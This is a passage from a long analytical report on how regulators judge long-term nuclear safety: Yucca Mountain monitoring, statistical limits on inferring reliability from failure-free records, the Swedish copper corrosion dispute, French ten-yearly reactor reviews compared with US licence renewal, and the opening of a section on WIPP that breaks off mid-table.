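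DOE intended to fill the gap by writing a test plan for each activity, with an expected range and "condition limits". If a result fell outside the limits, DOE would notify the NRC and then submit a report that evaluated the difference and, where appropriate, proposed corrections. But when DOE applied for permission to build, it had written only three of the plans, for earthquakes, rainfall and the effects of construction, and none of them covered the waste packages. The NRC would therefore have had to decide on construction before it knew what reading from a package would count as a warning.

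The right limit also varies widely between parameters. DOE's models used mean annual rainfall of roughly 190 to 300 millimetres for present and future climates, so one year with 320 millimetres would barely contradict them. The seepage prediction was much sharper. DOE expected the heat of the waste to keep liquid water from flowing into the tunnels for several hundred years after closure, and it did not anticipate any seepage in the unventilated test tunnel. Even a small, steady drip there would have been a serious result.

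The main risk in leaving the limits until later is that the licensee will set them itself, perhaps after seeing some of the data. DOE planned to handle changes to its monitoring documents under section 63.44, which allows some changes without the NRC's prior approval. The NRC could have reduced this risk by making approved limits a condition of the construction authorisation, at least for the barriers that contribute most to safety. Fixed limits have drawbacks too, since narrow ones produce false alarms and wide ones can miss a slow trend. But a regulator is in a stronger position if it agrees to a limit in advance than if it has to argue about a reading that the licensee has already explained away.

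### What the programme would have missed

DOE's basic duty is to provide data "where practicable", and it must monitor the waste packages "as long as practical" before closure. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable. DOE had the equipment to detect seepage remotely in sealed side tunnels, but it would have had to develop new technology for a tunnel that was both hot and highly radioactive. However, the conditions hardest on instruments are also among the hardest on the barriers, so the allowance is most likely to apply where data would be most useful. If DOE finds a measurement impracticable, the rule does not require it to compensate, for example by assuming worse performance from the barrier concerned.

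DOE would also have installed some barriers too late to monitor them in place for decades. It planned to put the drip shields over the waste shortly before closure and to seal the shafts and ramps only at the end. Its evidence about these barriers would therefore have come almost entirely from testing the seals beforehand and exposing samples of drip-shield metal in the heated tunnel.

The programme ends at permanent closure, and so does DOE's duty to compare readings with the design assumptions and report significant differences. When DOE applies to close the repository, it must still describe how it would monitor the site afterwards. DOE assumed that about 100 years would pass between the start of construction and closure. It predicted that water would not reach the tunnels until several hundred years after closure, so the programme would have finished before the barriers faced the conditions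 they were mainly designed for. Nor did DOE expect to find radionuclides from the repository in the monitoring wells during the programme, because the packages were unlikely to fail so early and groundwater carries contamination slowly. Clean wells would therefore not have distinguished a good repository from many bad ones. Predicting performance over such long periods from any short record is a separate, statistical problem.

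### Where the project stands

DOE submitted its application in June 2008 and asked to withdraw it in March 2010. The NRC's staff nevertheless completed their technical review. In December 2014 they found that DOE had met most of the administrative and programmatic requirements, which included those for performance confirmation (NRC, 2014). They still did not recommend that the NRC authorise construction, because the government did not fully control the land and lacked the water rights it needed, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Report gives Yucca positive review, stops short of full endorsement*.

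By then the licensing proceeding had resumed, but with limited funds and without DOE's active participation (Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects, 2019). The NRC has never authorised construction, and there is no waste in the mountain. Part 63, including Subpart F, was still in force in July 2026, but there was no repository to apply it to.

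## What a short monitoring period can show about a long future

A clean monitoring record is some evidence that a facility is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the monitoring window, the time people have to observe the facility before they must decide about it. To extend a repository's short record to the much longer period of concern, analysts can either count failures and extrapolate statistically, or measure the process that would cause a failure and calculate how long that process would take.

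### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every canister has the same constant chance λ of failing in any year, whatever its age, and that canisters fail independently. Let T be the number of canister-years observed, meaning canisters multiplied by years. The probability of seeing no failures is then e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

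*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T*

Finland has licensed a repository for 3,300 canisters. A generous calculation for a repository of that size assumes that all the canisters are in place from the first day and that any failure would be noticed. After 50 years without a failure, T is 165,000 canister-years and the upper limit is about 1.8 failures per 100,000 canister-years. At that rate, 1 − e^(−1.82), or about 84 per cent, of the canisters would fail within 100,000 years. The calculation does not predict this outcome, but it shows that 50 years without a failure cannot rule it out. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent of canisters in 100,000 years would require monitoring all 3,300 for about 9,000 years without a failure.

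Ageing makes the early data weaker still. At a constant failure rate, watching 3,300 canisters for 50 years provides as much evidence as watching 165,000 for one year. But a corroding canister's failure rate is not constant, because its wall can thin for thousands of years before anything leaks. If the rate rises in proportion to age, 50 years without a failure among the 3,300 canisters is compatible with half of them failing within about 1,400 years, compared with about 38,000 years at a constant rate. In the extreme case where every wall lasts exactly 1,000 years, 50 years of observation would show no failures, however many canisters were watched.

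### The same limit in software

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem when computers took over flight controls. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that often no one can show that a system meets such a requirement, because it could fall well short and still pass every practicable test. A clean record by itself is weak evidence about a much longer period. Someone who starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and then sees T hours without failure, should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at T/(T + t). That is one half for an equal period and about one in a thousand for a period a thousand times as long.

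In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a direct demonstration would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

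Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. When they tried this with data on six bugs from an earlier experiment, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even this estimate assumed that the trend would continue far beyond the data.

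The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testers cannot check for independence at such low failure rates. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence implies. A 100-year test would probably still not detect a joint failure. The assumption has held up poorly at failure rates high enough to observe. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli cite, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate barriers in a repository's safety case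 relies on a similar assumption.

Butler and Finelli concluded that an experiment can disprove such a model but can never confirm it for ultra-reliable software.

### Adding what experts already know

Before a repository or an aircraft is approved, its designers have calculations, component tests and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the operating record, but it usually requires a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which experts can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. The analyst then calculates the most pessimistic result that any distribution consistent with this information could give.

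Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied the method to self-driving vehicles. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death before a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its vehicles are as safe as the average American driver. They therefore asked the easier question of how likely the vehicles are to get through the next stage of operation without a mishap.

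Suppose experts are 90 per cent confident that a system has no fault, and it then runs for one window without failing. If it does have a fault, let x be the probability that the fault stays hidden for one window. The probability that the system also gets through the next r windows is

*(0.9 + 0.1·x^(1+r)) / (0.9 + 0.1·x)*

The experts have not said how often a fault would cause failures, so the method uses whichever x gives the lowest answer. A fault that strikes often would already have shown itself, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden in the next window too. The worst fault for one further window is in between, with a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden each time. The formula gives these results:

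| Length of the next period, in windows | Worst-case confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 92.7% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.1% |

A monitoring period without failures is useful evidence about the next period of the same length, but it adds almost nothing to the experts' original 90 per cent confidence when the future is a thousand times longer. Bishop and colleagues write that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". For a repository, 100,000 years is 2,000 times a 50-year monitoring period, and 50 years without failures raises worst-case confidence by only 0.04 of a percentage point.

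Even modest doubt about the prior case can greatly increase the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analyst who is 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but thinks it might otherwise be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10 per cent doubt. A performance assessment can similarly understate the risk if it reports a very small dose and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

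### How fast stages may grow

The same arithmetic gives a rule for staged approval. For a given prior confidence and tolerable risk, the next stage may be at most a fixed multiple of all the operation so far. With 90 per cent prior confidence, a regulator can allow about three times the past total if it wants to be 95 per cent sure of a mishap-free stage, but only about 0.3 times if it wants to be 99 per cent sure.

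Stages can therefore grow geometrically as long as nothing goes wrong. If each stage can be three times the total operation so far, one vehicle-month supports three more, then 12, then 48. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in this way. Flight tests cannot justify operating an aircraft type for its whole life, but they may justify six months with a few aircraft, and those six months help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

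A growing fleet uses up its allowance of further operation in less calendar time. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years, which supports five times as much further operation at 95 per cent confidence. The manufacturer then starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the period for which that confidence holds falls to 10 months. If it adds only three a month during the first year of production, the period never drops below about 15 months. A regulator using this rule would have to limit how fast the fleet grows as well as how long each stage lasts.

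A single mishap destroys the confidence, which is reasonable in the early stages but makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet that will have some accidents. The experts also have to justify their prior. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly claim that a driving system based on machine learning is fault-free, although the claim might be credible for a simple emergency-braking monitor in a mine or factory. For complex systems, they suggest claiming instead that the failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage. That works at first, but as the stages grow, the developer needs fresh evidence for a lower rate.

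The system and its use also have to stay the same, or the developer has to show that any change left it at least as safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a vehicle that moves to a less demanding setting and completes 200 failure-free scenarios there. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised worst-case confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, by which point confidence had almost stopped rising. Larger stages also do not reveal faults that come with age, because a thousand vehicles driven for a month provide plenty of evidence about traffic but none about ten-year-old brakes.

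### Measuring the mechanism

If counting failures adds so little over 100,000 years, nearly all the confidence in a repository has to come from understanding how its barriers would fail. The copper wall of a KBS-3 canister is 50 mm thick. To last 100,000 years, it can lose on average no more than

*50 mm / 100,000 years = 0.0005 mm, or 500 nanometres, per year*

At that rate, copper would lose 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 20 years, which a laboratory can measure. Measuring a few pieces of metal can therefore show whether corrosion is dangerously fast long before any canister comes close to leaking, while counting leaks over the same 20 years would not.

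Extrapolating from 20 years to 100,000 multiplies the measured loss by 5,000, so an error of one micrometre becomes 5 mm. The extrapolation also requires several assumptions. The copper has to corrode fairly evenly, because a deep pit can pierce the wall while the average loss is still small. Conditions have to stay as they were in the test, or change in ways that analysts can calculate. Corrosion has to breach the canister before cracking or anything else does. Sweden spent years arguing about these assumptions.

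### The Swedish copper dispute

SKB expects its copper canisters to be corroded first by oxygen and then by sulphide (Johansson, Svensson and colleagues, 2020, *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests*). The oxygen is trapped in the clay and the gaps around the canister, and there is only enough of it to do limited damage. The sulphide is dissolved in the groundwater and has to diffuse through dense clay to reach the copper, which keeps corrosion slow.

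The critics proposed that water itself can corrode copper. Gunnar Hultquist, of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, began an experiment in 1986 that, according to the critical website nonuclear.se, showed copper corroding in oxygen-free water. The website adds that other researchers confirmed the result by independent methods and that SKB tried hard to disprove it. If Hultquist was right, corrosion might not slow down when the trapped oxygen runs out.

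In its January 2018 opinion, the Land and Environment Court (2018) put this mechanism first among five uncertainties about the canister. The second was pitting by sulphide, which might be worse if the canister's heat evaporated incoming water and left salt behind. The others were cracking under stress in the presence of sulphide, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement. The court accepted that SKB's calculated risk was well below the legal limit, which left room for some further uncertainty. But SKB's safety analysis had not fully accounted for these five, and the court considered them too serious to fit within that margin. It also refused to take into account research that SKB might do after the government's decision.

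SSM recommended approval. According to MKG, an environmental group that opposed the application, SSM thought SKB could probably settle the canister questions later. SKB made a similar point in *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister*, noting that it would have to update its safety analysis at each licensing step. It maintained that corrosion would not affect long-term safety.

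The court and the regulator therefore disagreed about what a staged process may postpone, as well as about copper. The court had the better argument on postponement. It makes sense to postpone a question if the next stage will help answer it, as STUK did with rock classification. But excavating at Forsmark would reveal little about how copper behaves in oxygen-free water, and SKB could study that just as well before digging.

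### Twenty years at Äspö

Some of the relevant evidence came from an experiment already under way, the Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT). Between 1996 and 1999, SKB had installed seven test packages about 450 metres down in its Äspö laboratory. Each consisted of a heated copper pipe inside a stack of clay rings, with four small copper plates that SKB had weighed beforehand. In autumn 2019, after 20 years, SKB retrieved two of the packages, S2 and A3. The pipe in S2 had reached about 90°C, close to the peak temperature expected for a canister, and SKB had deliberately run A3 hotter, at 120°C or more.

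SKB could not weigh the pipes accurately enough to measure their copper loss, so Johansson and colleagues estimated it from the copper that had moved into the surrounding clay. For the plates, they used the loss in weight.

| Copper | Average depth lost in 20 years | The same loss spread evenly over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| S2 pipe, coolest to hottest parts | 0.2 to 4.8 micrometres | 10 to 240 nanometres a year |
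| A3 pipe, coolest to hottest parts | 0.2 to 13.8 micrometres | 10 to 690 nanometres a year |
| Plates from both packages | 0.7 to 1.3 micrometres | 35 to 65 nanometres a year |

The hottest part of the A3 pipe exceeded the 500-nanometre limit. If it kept corroding at 690 nanometres a year, a 50 mm wall would last only about 72,000 years. But SKB attributes most of the loss to trapped oxygen, which it thinks ran out in less than a year. If so, the annual figure means very little, because it averages a mostly early loss over however long the package stayed in the ground.

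Packages that SKB had retrieved earlier help to distinguish these readings. If corrosion had continued steadily, pipes should have lost about three times as much in 20 years as in six. In *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment*, written for SSM, Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021) found similar losses at similar temperatures in packages retrieved after roughly one, six and 20 years. Plates from the earlier packages had lost 1.5 to 4.8 micrometres, more than those from the 20-year packages, probably because local conditions and temperatures differed. They concluded that the pattern suggests early corrosion but does not prove it, and that the rate of about 0.7 micrometres a year most likely overstates long-term corrosion.

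There is no proof that oxygen caused the copper damage, largely because SKB designed LOT to study clay. SKB acknowledges this in its own report, and Lindén (2021) made the same point in a critical reading of the results. Nobody recorded when the oxygen ran out. Hicks and colleagues describe the possibility that microbes used it up before the heaters had warmed the copper for long, and that some oxygen-free process caused the damage. Copper losses were similar after different lengths of time, which they found did not support this explanation, but they could not exclude it.

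Whether the copper pitted is less settled. Nobody had mapped its surfaces beforehand, so it is hard to tell corrosion pits from marks left by machining. According to notes of a 2021 meeting (MKG, 2021), SKB treats every pit as corrosion. This is a cautious way to estimate pit depth, but it cannot show whether pitting happened or would continue. SKB also took no microscope sections from the hottest part of the A3 pipe. It said it had chosen its samples for practical reasons, because they came from the same clay blocks as the plates.

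The critics had reasons to distrust SKB's account as well as its method. SKB had first planned to retrieve the two packages after five years, and some critics believed it had waited to suppress the debate. SKB replied that internal documents from 1999 already mentioned a possible 20-year run. More troublingly, SSM's *Quality assurance review of SKB's copper corrosion experiments* (2010) had found that SKB's published report on another Äspö test, MiniCan, left out monitoring data indicating extremely high corrosion rates, without telling readers. Whatever caused those readings, outsiders cannot check a prediction if the licensee decides which measurements they see.

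SSM summarised the 2021 review as finding nothing in the LOT results to suggest that SKB's interpretation was wrong. That summary is fair for general corrosion, where the comparison between packages clearly favours SKB. The results are less informative about the court's other concerns, because the clay pressed on the copper less than it would in a repository and the packages were not exposed to radiation comparable to a repository's. The results were published in September 2020, after the court's opinion and before the government's decision.

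### Processes that have not begun

LOT could have refuted SKB's model, because trapped oxygen would have been a poor explanation if the 20-year pipes had lost three times as much copper as the six-year ones. A few decades are long enough to observe most of the early changes around a canister, including the heating, the loss of oxygen and the swelling of the clay, which took one to four years in most of the places SKB monitored. They are also long enough to check the rate of a process already under way. Operators of CO2 stores do something similar when they compare the movement of the injected gas with their models.

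Monitoring cannot reveal a process that has not begun. The clay at Forsmark might freeze in a much colder climate, a possibility the court examined, but instruments installed this century are unlikely to record it. Similarly, a low sulphide corrosion rate measured behind intact clay does not show how fast the copper would corrode if water had washed the clay away.

Researchers can test some of these processes in advance. They can freeze clay in a laboratory, or expose copper to far more sulphide than the groundwater now contains. But, like the specialists who chose what to measure at Yucca Mountain, they can only study processes they have thought of.

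## Reviewing reactors every ten years

A reactor regulator has an easier prediction to make than a repository regulator. It must decide whether a plant that has run for, say, 40 years can run for another ten. Suppose experts were 90 per cent sure at the start that the plant had no dangerous fault. After 40 years without a serious failure, the worst-case method that Bishop and colleagues applied to vehicles would make them about 99 per cent sure that the next ten years would also pass without one. The method assumes that the plant and its surroundings stay the same, but steel becomes brittle, engineers replace equipment, summers get hotter, and accidents elsewhere reveal hazards that the designers missed. In a periodic safety review, usually held every ten years, the operator reassesses the whole plant to look for such changes.

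### How a review works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the standard method. The current guide, the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), is known as SSG-25. A draft replacement, the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, is known as DS535. In both, the operator carries out the review and the regulator checks it. The draft describes these steps:

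1. The operator and the regulator agree on the scope, the standards for comparison and a cut-off date, after which the review ignores new standards and information.
2. Teams examine 14 "safety factors" and record where the plant exceeds current standards and where it falls short.
3. The operator ranks the shortcomings by their importance for safety.
4. A mixed team, including people who did not work on the separate factors, makes a global assessment of the whole plant.
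5. The operator proposes a dated plan of improvements. The regulator examines it, sometimes with its own calculations, and the two settle a final version.
6. The regulator decides whether the basis of the plant's licence is still valid and takes any licensing action that follows.

The 14 factors fall into five groups:

| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | Design; actual condition of equipment and structures; proof that equipment would work in accident conditions; ageing |
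| Safety analysis | Analysis of specified accidents; probabilistic risk assessment; hazards such as fire, flood and earthquake |
| Performance and experience | The plant's own safety record; lessons from operating experience |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; operating limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Radiological impact |

The global assessment is needed because shortcomings that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. It can also work in the plant's favour, since the IAEA draft accepts that well-trained operators with good procedures may make up for missing automatic protection, for example against a slow and very improbable fault. That is reasonable for one such fault, but if the same few people have to make up for several weaknesses during one emergency, they could fail at all of them together.

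DS535 keeps the 14 factors and the ten-year interval. It has separate chapters on plants that run beyond their planned life and on plants that have closed, and it covers plants made up of several small reactor modules. The global assessment must also check whether the operator has "practically eliminated" accidents with large or early releases. The last stage on the public record is a consultation of member states. An IAEA committee cleared the draft for this consultation in 2025, according to WNTI, a nuclear transport body. SSG-25 applies until the IAEA publishes its replacement.

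### Two questions in one review

French law requires a two-part review of every nuclear facility every ten years. EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026) describes both parts. EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's reactors, must first check that each reactor still meets the rules that apply to it and that ageing is under control. It must then reassess the risks using current knowledge and bring the plant's safety closer to that of the newest plants.

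Whether a plant matches its design and whether that design is safe enough are separate questions. A reactor from the 1980s may be in exactly the condition its designers intended and still have nothing to stop molten fuel from burning through the floor. A modern reactor may have a device for this but also have a wrongly installed valve.

If a plant no longer meets the basis of its licence, the IAEA expects the operator to act at once, without waiting for the review to finish. If the plant meets that basis but falls short of current standards, the operator has to make only the improvements that are "reasonably practicable".

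### Which gaps have to be closed

What a review achieves depends mostly on which improvements are reasonably practicable, because no operator can turn a 40-year-old reactor into a new one. The IAEA draft sorts shortcomings into three classes. Some need an improvement, which goes into the plan. Others matter too little to need one, and the operator records why and closes the case. For the rest, nobody can identify a reasonably practicable improvement, so the operator has to justify continuing to run the plant and reconsider the shortcoming later. If a risk is unacceptable, the operator should stop the operations concerned until it has made the change or put adequate interim measures in place.

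Cost-benefit analysis can help set priorities, but the result depends heavily on how long the plant will run. Suppose a modification costs €12 million and lowers the chance of a €100 billion accident by one in 100,000 per year. The expected benefit is €1 million a year, so the modification is worth making if the plant has 20 years left, but not if it has five. An operator that expects to close its plant soon can therefore justify leaving a safety gap unfixed, but the justification no longer holds if it later decides to keep the plant running. The regulator should then reopen every decision that relied on the earlier closing date.

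Countries also differ in how they treat safety measures whose costs and benefits are close. In British law, an operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the operator must still adopt one that costs somewhat more than its expected benefit.

### France's fourth reviews

French governments authorise reactors without an end date, so the ten-year review is the main scheduled opportunity to set new conditions. The fourth review matters most because the designers assumed that some of the equipment would last 40 years. It covers 52 reactors in two series, which are named after the reactors' electrical output in megawatts (MWe).

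The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until January 2025, when it merged with most of its technical support institute to form ASNR. Because the reactors within a series are nearly identical, EDF and the regulator first settle the questions common to all of them. Each reactor then has a ten-yearly outage, a shutdown of about five months for inspections and modifications. Afterwards EDF submits a report on that reactor, the local authorities hold a public inquiry, and the regulator can add requirements.

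| | 900 MWe series | 1,300 MWe series |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 32 | 20 |
| EDF proposed objectives | September 2013 | July 2017 |
| Regulator set common requirements | 23 February 2021, amended 19 December 2023 | 1 July 2025 |
| Schedule | Reviews from 2020 to 2031 | Outages from 2026 to 2034 |
| Last deadlines | 2036 | 2040 |
| Progress | 25 outages finished by the end of 2025 | First outage began on 2 January 2026 |

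The common phase saves a lot of work. According to ASNR, nearly 160 experts spent more than 180,000 hours on the 1,300 MWe studies, or about 9,000 hours per reactor. But the phase took more than seven years for the 900 MWe series and almost eight for the 1,300 MWe series. EDF submitted its report on Tricastin 1, the first 900 MWe reactor reviewed, in 2020, before ASN had set the common requirements. For the 1,300 MWe series, the requirements came six months before the first outage.

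ASNR's *Décision no 2025-DC-016* (2025) sets the binding requirements for the larger reactors. Several address the first question, whether the plant works as its safety case assumes. By the end of the outage, EDF must correct the faults it already knows about, unless it can justify a delay. It must replace insulation that a burst pipe could shred into fibres, because the fibres could obstruct the recirculation of cooling water from the bottom of the reactor building. Each main emergency generator must be able to provide at least 5 per cent more power than the equipment it supplies needs.

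Most of the large construction work addresses the second question, for which the benchmark is the EPR, a newer French design. By the end of the outage, EDF must install a system that removes heat from the reactor building after a core melt without venting radioactive gas. It must also prepare a dry area where molten fuel can spread out before water floods it. ASNR found EDF's plans for this area insufficient and also required it to thicken the concrete floor. EDF must also recalculate the extreme heat that each plant must withstand, allowing for climate change over the ten years to the next review, a much safer period to forecast than the plant's remaining life.

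The rest of the work can wait until the fourth refuelling shutdown after the outage, usually about six years later. It includes a second cooling system for the spent fuel pool and stronger earthquake protection for the building's filtered vent. ASNR justifies the delay on the grounds that contractors have limited capacity and operators need time to learn the new systems. As a result, a reactor will have the full set of improvements for only about four of the ten years before its next review.

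### What the reviews have changed

ASNR judges that the fourth reviews are significantly improving safety and proceeding smoothly. The several hundred physical changes to the 1,300 MWe reactors, including systems new to the series, support this. The size of the improvement is less clear, because ASNR's public summary of the 1,300 MWe review gives no figure for how much the changes reduce the risk of a core melt.

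Some of the changes originated outside the reviews. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, ASN issued orders in 2012 and 2014 requiring every plant to install a "hardened safety core", equipment that would keep working through extreme earthquakes and floods. These orders came before the fourth reviews, which provided the schedule and the long shutdowns for completing the work.

ASNR has told the public that the older reactors will still be less safe than an EPR, which has a better layout, a better-protected building for spent fuel and more safety systems. Changing any of these in an existing plant would be difficult, so the "reasonably practicable" standard has worked as intended by allowing the gaps to remain.

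The regulator, ASN, has been more flexible about deadlines than about requirements. According to its *Nuclear Power Plants Going Beyond 40 Years* (2021), EDF had five years after each reactor's report to complete the work, or six for the first seven reactors. In October 2023 EDF asked for more time, for reasons including technical setbacks, strain on the electricity grid and too many reviews at once for its engineers, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN to extend deadline for upgrades to 900 MWe reactors* (2023). ASN agreed, and Tricastin 1 now has until 2028 instead of 2026 to complete some modifications, the year before the fifth round of ten-yearly outages begins in 2029.

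ASNR formally holds that a reactor must shut down if EDF cannot carry out the required work. That threat is believable for one reactor, but much less so when a whole series is late for the same reasons and the country depends on it for electricity. ASNR has more leverage through publicity, because EDF must report every year on what it has finished, what remains and whether its contractors can meet the dates.

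Other countries do not always make the improvement plan binding. In South Africa, a campaign group asked whether the utility Eskom had met the conditions for running its Koeberg plant longer. The National Nuclear Regulator (2025) replied that the milestones the group had asked about, which came from Eskom's review plan, were the company's internal project schedules. Even a review that correctly identifies every gap can change little if nobody can enforce the dates for fixing them.

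### The American alternative

The United States has no periodic safety review. NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant, and the agency increases its inspections when a plant's results get worse. The NRC can issue an order or a new rule whenever a new problem appears. An operator must apply for a licence renewal to run a plant beyond its first 40 years.

Because of two rules, this system mostly does not address the second question, how far a plant falls short of current standards. The first is the licence renewal rule, which deals mainly with the ageing of long-lived parts and with environmental effects. The NRC does not compare the whole design with current standards at renewal, because it assumes that its everyday regulation keeps the existing basis of the licence adequate. The second is the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109), which restricts the changes the NRC can require at plants it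 has already approved. The agency must generally show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It need not weigh the cost if the plant does not meet existing requirements or if the change is necessary for adequate protection.

France and the United States differ mainly in who has to justify the gap between an old plant and a new one. In France, EDF has to bring its reactors closer to the standard of the newest ones and explain what it cannot do. In the United States, the regulator has to justify requiring changes to an approved plant. If a modification's benefit is uncertain, an operator will probably have to make it in France but not in the United States.

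Supporters of the American approach can point out that it deals with problems as they arise. The IAEA draft accepts that a continuous programme can achieve the same results as a periodic review, and that it avoids making many modifications at once. EDF's experience supports this, since the company says the fourth reviews affected its staff and sites more than anything since it built the fleet. Owners also get predictable rules. They invested in a design the government approved, and they do not have to pay for changes of small or unproven value.

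The argument for periodic review is that a regulator who handles issues one at a time may never assess their combined effect. Twenty small changes can each be acceptable alone but together overload an emergency generator. The IAEA draft also accepts the alternative only if its scope, frequency, depth and rigour are sufficient. The American system probably meets that condition for the first question, because inspectors constantly check plants against their licences. It is weaker on the second question, which nobody is required to ask about the plant as a whole.

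More countries now have to choose between periodic review and fixed licence terms, or combine them. More than two-thirds of the world's reactors are over 30 years old, according to the second edition of the OECD NEA's *Legal Frameworks for Long-Term Operation of Nuclear Power Reactors*. It covers 29 countries and describes governments considering operation past 50 or 60 years, and possibly up to 80. Many countries have changed their laws since the first edition in 2019. The two approaches are compatible, and the IAEA's *Use of Periodic Safety Review for Long Term Operation* explains how the third or fourth review can support a decision to operate a reactor beyond its original term.

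Recent changes in the United States have mainly made reviews faster. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide applications for continued operation within a year. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency has since extended the licences of the two reactors at Hatch, in Georgia, from 60 to 80 years after a review of less than 12 months. The first renewal for Diablo Canyon, in California, took three years, according to World Nuclear News' *Diablo Canyon receives licence renewals*. A short review can still be thorough, especially for a plant whose licences have been renewed before. But renewal is the closest American equivalent to a comprehensive review, and Hatch's new licences run until 2054 and 2058.

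### What a ten-year interval misses

The IAEA considers ten years appropriate because standards, equipment, staff and surroundings are all likely to change in that time. With a longer gap, operators might find important problems late, and people who remember the previous review would have left. These reasons are sensible, but they would support eight or twelve years equally well. Individual faults can also develop in much less than ten years.

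In autumn 2021 EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, one of four reactors in its 1,450 MWe series. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment, and EDF had not expected it in those pipes. EDF had shut down all four reactors by the end of the year, and it then examined the rest of the fleet. In March 2023 it reported a crack up to 23 mm deep in a 27 mm thick pipe wall at Penly 1, in the 1,300 MWe series.

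The review cycle helped, because inspectors found the first cracks during Civaux 1's ten-yearly outage. But the cracks had developed while the reactor was running between reviews, and under a strict ten-year timetable the other reactors would have kept operating until their own reviews. EDF responded within weeks because it could inspect or shut down a plant without waiting for a review. According to World Nuclear News, the stress corrosion also set back the reviews by disrupting EDF's outage schedule, and was one of EDF's reasons for requesting later deadlines.

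Standardisation made the problem larger, because reactors similar enough for 20 of them to share one set of studies are also likely to share design weaknesses. A regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting a few reactors in each series early, before the rest reach the same age.

The response to Fukushima involved a different kind of delay. ASN ordered the hardened safety core without waiting for the next reviews, but EDF has until 2040, 29 years after the accident, to complete it at the last reactors. EDF took faster interim steps, including setting up a rapid-response force with mobile equipment. In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators by the end of 2016 at the latest. Portable equipment can be bought faster than permanent systems can be built, but it depends more on people connecting it correctly during a disaster. Continuous regulation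 led to a faster response in this case, though the French programme will eventually be more thorough.

A ten-year review cycle is too short for energy planning. *Poursuite de fonctionnement des CNPE au-delà de 50 ans* (2026) states that it does not let the government anticipate safety problems early enough. France commissioned most of its reactors within about a decade, so it may also have to close them within a short period. Flamanville 3, its newest reactor, took more than 16 years to build. If a review at year 50 showed that a series of reactors could not safely continue operating, the government would have no time to replace them. ASNR has therefore asked EDF to justify now, outside the normal cycle, the assumption that its reactors can run to 60 years and beyond. The work concentrates on irreplaceable parts, such as the reactor vessel and the containment building.

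## Recertifying the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, and the 2014 release

Unlike France's ten-yearly review, which covers a whole reactor from its pipes to its staffing, the scheduled review of WIPP covers only whether the repository will contain its waste for 10,000 years after disposal ends. It does not cover the safety of the mine while people work in it. In February 2014 a drum of waste burst underground at WIPP and released radioactivity into the open air.

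### The repository and its regulators

WIPP lies 655 metres down in a bed of salt near Carlsbad, in south-eastern New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste, which is contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, chiefly plutonium. Most of this waste is gloves, rags, tools and sludge from making nuclear weapons. Federal law bars spent fuel and high-level waste from the site. Miners cut panels of seven rooms each, workers fill the rooms with drums and boxes, and the salt creeps inward until it encloses the waste. The first waste arrived in March 1999. By March 2024 the site had used 43 per cent of the 175,564 cubic metres that Congress allows, according to the Department of Energy's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal Panels* (2026).

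The NRC, which would have licensed Yucca Mountain, does not license WIPP. Four other bodies share the oversight:

| Body | What it oversees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Containment for 10,000 years, and doses to the public during operation | Modify, suspend or revoke the certification |
| New Mexico Environment Department | Hazardous chemicals in the waste | Grant, change or revoke a ten-year permit |
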